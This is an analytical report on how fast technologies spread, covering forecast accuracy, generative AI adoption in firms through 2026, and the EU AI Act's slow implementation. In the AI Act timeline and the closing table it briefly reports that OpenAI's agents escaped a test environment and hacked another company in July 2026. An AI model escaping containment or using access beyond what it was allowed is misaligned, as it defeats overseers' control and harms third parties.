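It is harder to tell whether technologies typically take longer than expected, because the well-known cases are not a random sample. Historians study factory electrification and telephone switching partly because they took so long, and a technology that spread on schedule leaves less to explain. Hospital records, telehealth and solar power are no more representative, as they were chosen here because they spread quickly.

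Failed technologies create the opposite bias, because studies of how long technologies took to spread usually include only those that did. Wagenvoort's 120 histories, for example, include only technologies whose growth had completed an S-curve. If experts in 1965 expected a technology by 1985 and it never arrived, it is later than any technology in the sample but isn't included. Forecasts are also a biased sample of opinion, because people who think a technology is impossible seldom publish a date for it.

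An unbiased test of whether adoption takes longer than expected would start with a complete set of dated forecasts, chosen before anyone checked the results. Each forecast would need to define adoption, such as half of all hospitals using a system every day. Researchers would keep the forecasts that had not yet come true and count them as late by at least the time since the predicted date. They would also separate people predicting their own projects from outside observers, since the planning fallacy applies mainly to the first group.

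The closest attempt is probably *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead, of which 128 concerned technology. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. By this standard, 37 per cent of the technology forecasts succeeded. Mullins concluded that forecasts across all subjects were as likely to be too early as too late.

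That result may not contradict the idea that change usually takes longer than expected, because the timing figures leave out much of the evidence. Mullins could measure the error only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, and these events came about a year earlier than forecast on average. She dropped twelve others as outliers because their errors exceeded 23 years. If all twelve came late, as her description implies, including them would move the average to slightly late. She could not calculate an error for a further 187 forecasts because she found no date on which they came true.

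The analysis included 58 forecasts by experts, all but one from a 1964 RAND study. Nineteen came true, on average about six years earlier than predicted. Counting only those 19 makes the experts look too cautious, because it leaves out the 39 that had not come true.

A fixed list avoids this problem because the failures stay on it. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, and his judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half in every other field. This modestly supports the view that experts expect too much too soon, though information technology is an important exception.

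Neither study tests how long organisations take to adopt a technology once they can buy it. Most of the forecasts are about whether something would exist, or how large a population or an economy would be. No published study seems to have fully tested whether adoption typically takes longer than expected, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

### Conditions for fast adoption

The three technologies were already mature when their use took off. Hospitals could buy working record systems, patients had telephones and webcams, and solar panels had been generating electricity for decades. These cases show that a working technology can spread quickly after a long delay, but not that one can go from invention to wide use in a few years.

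In each case, a government also changed who paid. Under HITECH, hospitals received money for adopting electronic records and later lost money if they didn't. Medicare began to pay as much for a video call as for an office visit, and Germany guaranteed the income from solar panels. The earlier spread of mammography software also fits this pattern, since Medicare paid radiologists extra to use it.

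Finally, people could start using the technology without first redesigning their work, most clearly with solar panels and telephone appointments. Hospital record systems were much more disruptive, but a hospital could collect its payment for a basic version and leave the harder changes for later. That is probably why hospitals installed the systems so long before they saw the benefits.

Adopters also had a reason not to wait. Hospitals without electronic records faced penalties from 2015, patients in 2020 needed care before the pandemic ended, and Germany guaranteed lower prices to people who installed solar panels later. These pressures reduced the advantage of waiting for a cheaper or better product, as farmers had done with early tractors.

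Money and deadlines do not work equally well on everyone. HITECH offered payments to hospitals and office-based doctors, and both faced the threat of lower Medicare payments, but only 60 per cent of eligible office-based doctors took part. Small practices had fewer staff to install a new system and less money to cover the cost until the payment arrived.

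## Generative AI in firms, 2022 to 2026

American hospitals installed electronic records quickly because the government paid them to, but ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, spread faster without such payments. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to company figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* gives 1.2 billion for late September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. By December more than 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

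These counts come from OpenAI itself, and they are a poor guide to how people use AI at work. A person who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day. The gradualism argument depends more on what happens inside firms, where new ways of working can affect jobs and output. Published estimates of AI use in firms differ by a factor of more than four, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions.

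### Why estimates range from 18 to 78 per cent

The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms, mostly small | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
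| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Any AI at the firm | 78% of workers are at firms that use it |

All three results could be true at once. A town might have nine shops with five employees each and one factory with 455. If only the factory uses AI, and only 100 of its workers use it, a survey of firms would find that 10 per cent use AI, and a survey of workers would find that 20 per cent do. The share of workers employed at a firm that uses AI would be 91 per cent.

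In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of all firms but employ only 27 per cent of workers, while the 0.9 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56 per cent. Large firms also use AI more than small ones. Allen therefore thinks the mix of firms and people in each survey is probably the main reason the results differ.

But weighting by employment seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the Census Bureau's survey and the survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies that weighting to the bureau's data from November 2025 to January 2026. This raises the bureau's figure for AI use from 18 to 32 per cent, still 46 points below the executives' figure. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 35 per cent told the Census Bureau in March 2026 that they used AI.

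The rest of the gap probably comes from how people understand the question and who answers it. Allen suggests that firms may think the Census Bureau is asking only about substantial use. About one in ten respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives know more about their firms, but they may feel pressure to report that they are keeping up.

Adoption figures also depend on the period and frequency of use they measure. In the survey of workers, 41 per cent used generative AI for their jobs at all, 35 per cent had used it in the past week, and only 12 per cent had used it every day that week. OpenAI reported one billion monthly users in June 2026 and one billion weekly users in August, which are different measures.

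Surveys of unusual groups produce the highest figures. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Owners who seek out business training are probably keener on new tools than most, so the 86 per cent does not contradict the Census Bureau's lower figures. Only 15 per cent of the owners surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

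### The Census series and its break

The Census Bureau has the longest regular series on AI use by American firms, but it changed the question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounts. The table draws on Allen, on *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), and on a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed. The first two rows are calculated from the yearly increases that Yu and colleagues report.

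| Date | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Producing goods or services | about 4% |
| October 2024 | Producing goods or services | about 6% |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| End of 2025 | Any business function | about 18% |
| Late April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Any business function | just over 21% |

Anyone who overlooked the change in the question would conclude that adoption nearly doubled in two months, so Poleg marks the break on his chart in *Firms using AI*. The new question raised reported use by 159 per cent among manufacturers but by only 47 per cent in professional services. Many manufacturers had probably answered no to the old question because they were using AI in the office and not on the factory floor.

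The old question also helped make it seem that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the share, weighted by employment, had slipped by a percentage point to 11 per cent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". In the survey of workers, however, use at work was then growing faster than in any earlier quarter. The Census series has also risen since, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that it had reached 22 per cent.

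That is a rise of about six percentage points a year on the new question. The share of workers who use generative AI rose by nearly ten points in the year to November 2025. American hospitals adopted electronic records at almost 11 points a year, with billions of dollars in subsidies, so AI adoption is fast but not unprecedented. Adopting AI also requires far less. A hospital had to replace its records system, whereas a firm can answer yes to the Census Bureau's question because one employee drafted an advertisement with a chatbot.

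Every two weeks, the Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Such regular, dated forecasts of adoption are rare in the history of technology. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share of users would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. By the fourth quarter of 2025, slightly over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. Adoption therefore took longer than firms expected at first, as the planning fallacy would predict, but not later. Six months is too short a horizon to test the claim that change takes decades longer than people think.

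### Deployment or diffusion?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who cite figures like these confuse deployment with diffusion. OpenAI can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people's work changes only as they learn what to use it for and reorganise around it. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay, discusses an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, which seemed to be a faster uptake than the personal computer's. But trying a chatbot was a much smaller commitment, because it cost nothing and a computer cost thousands of dollars. In the same survey, generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, measured by intensity of use, AI might be spreading more slowly than the computer did.

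The slow uptake of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, supports their point. OpenAI first offered one in September 2024. According to its chief executive, Sam Altman, 7 per cent of subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of free users used one on a given day in the summer of 2025. But a supplier can shorten this kind of delay quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and within days the shares had risen to 24 per cent of subscribers and 7 per cent of free users.

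The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is data on how much firms use AI after they buy it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. It measures use in output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, it grew about fourfold, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

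This is growth in how intensively people use AI, so the objection that they merely have access to it doesn't apply. Output tokens are still an imperfect measure of useful work, because longer answers contain more tokens but aren't necessarily more helpful. All five researchers also worked for OpenAI, three as employees and two as paid contractors.

Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than a count of users, because firms rarely keep paying for something they never use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed first-half revenue of $16.3 billion before it sold shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. More than half of the 500 largest American companies had each brought it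 at least $100,000 in a year. By December, Mediasat put quarterly revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI.

Anthropic claims "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" in its IPO filing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company that wants to sell its shares has an incentive to make this claim, and revenue can't establish it. A few heavy users can account for much of the total, and Anthropic warns in the filing that it will depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future. Allen raises the possibility that demand from a few fields, such as software engineering, could justify the investment in AI. If so, revenue could keep growing quickly while most offices changed very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third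 quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

The two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's output. The effect of computers was hard to see in the productivity statistics of the 1980s partly because firms had so few of them, and the same may be true of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that user counts exaggerate how far AI has spread, but their claim about intensity of use has become harder to defend. Intensity was low in 2024 but has since grown much faster than the number of adopters.

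### Wide use with little measured effect

If AI's effects depend on how much people use it, as gradualists claim, firms that use it lightly should see little change. The largest survey of executives, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), found roughly that. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to question senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They chose executives because people who run a firm usually know most about its plans.

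| Result | Average across the four countries |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 69% |
| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week |
| No effect on employment over the past three years | more than 90% |
| No effect on productivity over the past three years | 89% |
| Expected effect on productivity over the next three years | +1.4% |
| Expected effect on employment over the next three years | −0.7% |

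Executives put the average productivity gain so far at 0.29 per cent, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). If the 89 per cent who reported no effect are right, the other 11 per cent of firms gained about 2.6 per cent on average. That would be a good result for those firms, but too small and too rare to change an economy.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence that AI has had no effect. An executive could easily miss a gain of half a per cent among everything else that affects sales per employee. The three-year period also begins when few firms used generative AI. Use was still rising when the survey ended, and klementoninvesting notes in *High hopes* that the share of British firms using AI had grown from 61 per cent in early 2025 to 71 per cent in January 2026.

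There are also reasons to doubt the forecasts. Executives were predicting results at their own firms, where the planning fallacy is strongest. The averages depend on an optimistic minority, since 60 per cent of the firms expected no effect on productivity in the next three years either. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. At least one group will be wrong, and the forecasts are specific enough to check in 2029.

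Denmark has better evidence on workers, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and those whose employers didn't.

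In the 2025 version of their paper, chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time, but very little of that reached their pay. This is strong evidence that the first two years of chatbots did not disrupt these jobs, but weaker evidence about 2026. The surveys ended before most firms had access to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Danish wages also depend partly on collective agreements, so they may respond slowly even if the work changes.

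In the Census Bureau's supplement, 57 per cent of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist workers with tasks, and 2 per cent of firms reported that it had reduced employment. But firms that used AI in more functions, or spent more on it, were more likely to have cut jobs, so the effects of today's light use may be a poor guide to those of heavy use.

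Chatterji and colleagues found broader use among OpenAI's customers when they examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sent six months after each organisation adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. Employees in almost every kind of job used it, mainly to write documents, do technical work and draft messages. Trainees and other early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. Executives who judge a tool by their own habits could therefore underestimate how much their staff rely on it.

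These organisations are not typical. Among listed American companies, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had 424. Adopters had also spent more per employee on administration, research and software in earlier years. That fits the research on computers in the 1990s, in which firms with skilled staff and flexible organisation gained most. But companies that spend more in these areas may just have more desk work that a chatbot can do.

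### Deep adoption in the largest companies

Yu and colleagues tried to separate serious use of AI from talk about it. They extracted every paragraph about AI from the annual reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, filed with the financial regulator from 2016 to 2025. Companies must file these reports and can face penalties for misleading statements in them, which should limit exaggeration. A language model then scored each company for each year. A score of 1 meant no sign of current use, 3 meant use in particular products or processes, 4 meant use in production with an expected financial result, and 5 meant that the company had built AI into its core strategy and operations.

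In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4. The combined share of 21 per cent was up from 5 per cent in 2022. Two thirds of the companies that scored 5 were in the technology sector. About 62 per cent of technology companies scored 4 or 5, compared with about one in seven companies in other sectors. Banks clearly show the difference between trying AI and depending on it, since about 85 per cent of them scored 3 and none scored 5.

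The method probably overstates how much technology companies have changed their own work. A company that sells AI can score 5 because AI is central to its strategy, even if its staff work much as before. Yu and colleagues give Meta's filing as an example of a 5, but much of the passage they quote is about the systems that rank posts and recommend content, which Meta had used for years before ChatGPT.

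Companies with higher scores did not have higher revenue per employee. Among technology companies, profit margins averaged 14.4 per cent at a score of 1, 12.4 per cent at 3 and 17.4 per cent at 5. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve, but it describes profits, not productivity. The averages also compare different companies, so they don't show that any one company's margin fell and then recovered as it adopted AI. Profitable companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

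Consultants and executives describe the same gap between trying AI and reorganising around it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites a Deloitte finding that 34 per cent of enterprises use AI to transform their core processes or products. This is well above the figure from company filings, but survey respondents can define transformation loosely. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, describes a guest at a private dinner for human-resources executives who reported inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the spending had achieved.

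### Software, where the barriers are low

Programmers should be among the first to avoid these problems. Their work is already text on a computer, and they can often tell whether code works by running it. They usually choose their own tools, and regulators don't have to approve those tools except in a few safety-critical fields. Even so, it has been surprisingly hard to show how much AI speeds up software development.

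Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they had it. Afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools, the estimates suggested a modest gain in speed. By then many developers refused to take part, or held back some tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. Their reluctance is evidence that developers had adopted AI, but it also made the effect of AI harder to measure.

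The METR experiments were small, but studies of many projects also show that writing code faster does not mean finishing software faster. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that had begun using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. Developers added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings about possible faults rose by 30 per cent and the complexity of the code by 41 per cent, and both stayed high. More complicated code takes longer to change, which probably explains part of the later slowdown.

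Code review is another constraint. On most software projects, a developer submits a change as a "pull request", and someone else reads it before it becomes part of the product. If AI doubles the number of pull requests, reviewers have twice as much to read. They may also need to read more carefully, because the developer may not fully understand the submitted code.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang measured how much of the extra code written with AI reached users. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not increase to match. In the most extreme case, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of that work may have improved the software without adding releases,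 but if it had made the products much more attractive, downloads should have risen to match.

As with AT&T's telephone switches, automating one task is not enough. A software firm that automates coding still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use the product.

### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that build AI have fewer obstacles to using it than anyone else. Their engineers get new models before the public does, understand how they work and don't have to send confidential data to another company. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic made this change in about fifteen months, whereas Iowa's farmers, the fastest adopters of hybrid corn, took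 five years to make a change of that size.

Research has also changed quickly, though later. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work. OpenAI reported the same month that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

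Outsiders can't verify these figures, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much work Claude had led. Even if the figures are accurate, the share of code a model writes is a weak measure of its share of the work, since an engineer can spend a day deciding on ten important lines while the model writes a thousand routine ones.

The best check on the figures is whether the laboratories as a whole have sped up to match. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. This finding is more credible than most of its claims about AI, because the company is proud of how much work its models do and would have preferred a more impressive result.

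A high share of code and a modest gain in speed can easily both be true. Let c be the share of development time that goes on coding, and suppose that AI makes coding k times as fast. If the other steps take as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c / k)

| Share of time spent on coding (c) | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 5 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
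|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

If coding takes less than half of the time, even instant coding cannot double the overall pace. Laboratories also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run on scarce computers and interpret the results. The formula may understate the benefit because it leaves out any work that researchers attempt only because coding has become easier. But it explains why a company could hand most of its coding to AI without doubling its speed.

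### What the difference reveals about the causes of delay

Organisations with access to nearly the same models have adopted them at very different speeds. A bank can buy Claude from Anthropic, yet in 2025 no bank in the S&P 500 had built AI deeply into its business. Access and price therefore can't explain most of the difference.

Institutions explain some of it. Peck reports that banks have held back because they fear hackers or having to pay if an AI agent buys something a customer did not want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told her that companies halt such projects if they think they could be held responsible later. An AI laboratory that tries an agent on its own code has no customer to compensate if the code fails a test. Anthropic's filing lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. That matches the theory of structural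 inertia, although Anthropic sells AI and has an incentive to blame its customers rather than its product.

The technology's limits also partly explain slow adoption. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an analysis of one million conversations with Claude and one million records of its use by other software, all from November 2025. Claude succeeded less often as tasks became more complex, and Anthropic cut its estimate of the resulting productivity gains roughly in half. A firm that used AI only for simple tasks in 2025 may have judged its abilities sensibly, much like the farmers who waited for better tractors.

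The timing of growth at OpenAI's customers also suggests that better products matter. In early 2026, use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated at the same time in organisations that had adopted it at different dates. If each organisation had mainly needed time to learn, those that started earlier should have accelerated earlier. The shared acceleration more likely came from something that reached all of them at once, such as a better model or new features. The delay before it was at least partly due to the technology's limited capability, and it ended within months.

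The laboratories have fewer institutional obstacles than ordinary firms and mostly do the kind of work AI does best, so comparing the two does not clearly separate the effect of institutions from the effect of the task. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic acknowledges that findings about its own engineers do not carry over directly to other organisations. A fairer comparison would be between programmers at a bank and programmers at a laboratory, who have similar tasks but work under different rules. If the bank's programmers lagged far behind with the same tools, institutions would be the likely cause. Comparing the laboratory's lawyers and accountants with its programmers would help to show how much depends on the task.

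Still, the laboratories show which barriers remain when reluctance, cost and legal worries have mostly gone. Their engineers handed over most of their coding in little more than a year, so habit is a weak barrier among people who want the technology and can easily check its output. The remaining steps still took people and computing time, so the overall pace did not double. Those steps protect the rest of society from sudden change only while AI is bad at them, and by Anthropic's own estimate, the share of research that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

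## How long public rules take: the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Whether society has time to adjust to AI depends on how fast organisations adopt it and how fast governments act. Response time is how long an institution takes to notice a problem, decide on a measure and put it into effect. The European Union's AI Act is a good case for measuring response time because every stage has a date.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

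| Date | Stage | Time since proposal | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – | GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often contradicted itself |
| 6 December 2022 | Council settles its position | 1 year 7 months | ChatGPT, six days old, answered questions and wrote short programs but made up facts |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree | 2 years 8 months | GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam |
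| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months | Google DeepMind's systems had just solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months | GPT-5, released that week, could do about half of software tasks that take a skilled person two hours |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months | OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked another company |
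| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring | 6 years 7 months | – |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products | 7 years 3 months | – |

The last two dates come from an amendment adopted in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the original dates were 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, so the amendment delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

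### Redrafting after ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. This worked for software that grades exams, but a general-purpose model can grade an exam, write a poem or screen job applicants. For most chatbots, the proposal's only requirement was to tell people they were dealing with a machine. Governments in the Council noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared, but their position of December 2022 left the Commission to work out the details later.

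Parliament added specific duties for general-purpose AI models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final text requires every provider to document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

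Legislators agreed on these rules about 12 months after ChatGPT's release, which is fast for a law that covers 27 countries. They could move that quickly because they already had a bill in front of them. But nobody could enforce the rules until 44 months after the release, and about 32 of those months came after the agreement. For the final year, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not investigate or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

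### What took so long

Negotiating and passing the Act took the first 39 months. Parliament took almost 26 months to agree on its position, as members spent months disputing which committee should lead and proposed more than 3,000 amendments. Negotiations with the Council took another six months, and legal checks, final votes and publication took nearly eight.

The high-risk duties also needed technical standards. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be suitably accurate and robust, but it does not specify what tests a company should run. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply, so the authorities have to prove otherwise. Without the standards, each company has to interpret the law for itself and risk being wrong.

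The Commission requested standards in ten areas in May 2023, seven months before legislators agreed on the text the standards were supposed to support. The due date then moved repeatedly.

| When people gave the date | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | April 2025 |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| October 2025 | End of 2026 |

The second date comes from an interview with the chair of the drafting group on the day the Act entered into force (Brandstätter, 2024, *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*). Over the next 14 months, the expected finish date slipped by 12 months. This is a typical case of the planning fallacy, since the forecasters were predicting how long their own work would take.

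*Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the drafters that the Council of the EU circulated, gives their reasons for the delay. The subject was new and technically complex, people from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, changed their usual procedure. Under the changes described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well.

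The first standard covers only one of the ten areas, how companies should manage quality. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was nearly 41 months after the request, longer than the EU took to negotiate the whole Act.

National governments were late too. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name one authority to supervise the market and another to oversee the organisations that certify AI systems. Euronews reported that month that Germany was among those that missed the deadline. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 countries had named both authorities, 12 had made partial progress and six had named neither.

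The Commission also missed its deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and in May 2026 it published only a draft. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, argues in IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that companies should get the same extra time that policymakers gave themselves.

### The 2026 amendment

By then many companies and politicians wanted lighter rules as well as more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law.

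The negotiators were under pressure to agree before the old deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise begin without the standards. Twelve hours of talks in late April ended without a deal, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, but the two sides reached one in May. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties would have applied.

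In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), legislators attribute the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and national authorities. They also concede that complying had become a heavier burden than expected. These reasons are genuine but don't fully explain the amendment. It also weakened a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025 and needed no technical standard. Pressure to simplify the rules clearly had some effect too, though the late standards gave supporters of simplification their best argument.

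The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to law, so EU legislators can act quickly. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under another law, after sexually explicit fake images made with its chatbot Grok appeared there. Legislators used the amendment to ban AI systems that make such images without consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December, about ten months after the investigation began. As with general-purpose models, they could add the rule to a bill already under negotiation.

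### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gave the classic account of why governments struggle to control new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge cites a British royal commission from the early days of the car that thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

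The rules on general-purpose models partly fit this dilemma. In 2021 the drafters could have written rules for these models with little opposition, but they did not foresee the need. By late 2023 the need was obvious, and three large governments had domestic companies to protect. Their opposition weakened the rules but did not stop them.

The dilemma explains the high-risk duties much less well. People already knew in 2021 that hiring software could discriminate. Reuters had reported in 2018 that Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool for that reason. Legislators agreed on a remedy, but the standards and authorities needed to apply it were not ready.

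Collingridge thought control was still possible, and advised governments to choose measures they could easily correct if those measures turned out to be wrong. The EU's Act has been fairly easy to amend, although companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to.

The "pacing problem" is the idea that law falls behind because technology changes faster. The legal scholar Gary Marchant set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that it has two causes. Laws often assume that technology will not change, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to adapt.

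The 2021 proposal clearly illustrates the first cause, since it assumed that each AI system has one purpose. The evidence for the second is weaker, because legislators adapted the bill to ChatGPT within about a year and passed the amendment in eight months. The longest delays came from the standards bodies and national governments that had to put the law into practice. Marchant's account would fit the Act better if it put more weight on what happens after a law passes.

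### Faster responses

Governments have responded to AI much faster than the EU did with its Act, but the fastest measures have tended to be either non-binding or based on existing powers. The table includes some of the best-known examples. The times are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Measured from | Time taken | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
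| White House accord with six companies | July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents | 11 weeks | Nothing that a court can enforce |
| US Senate bill on an AI Safety Board | The same hack | 10 weeks to introduction | Nothing unless it passes |
| Italian order against ChatGPT | ChatGPT's release | 4 months | OpenAI had to stop using Italians' personal data until it made changes |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | ChatGPT's release | 8 months | Public services must control content, and influential ones need a security assessment |
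| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | Investigation into X | 10 months | Nobody may sell or use them |
| California's law on frontier AI | Introduction of the bill | 12 months | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction of the bill | 22 months | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
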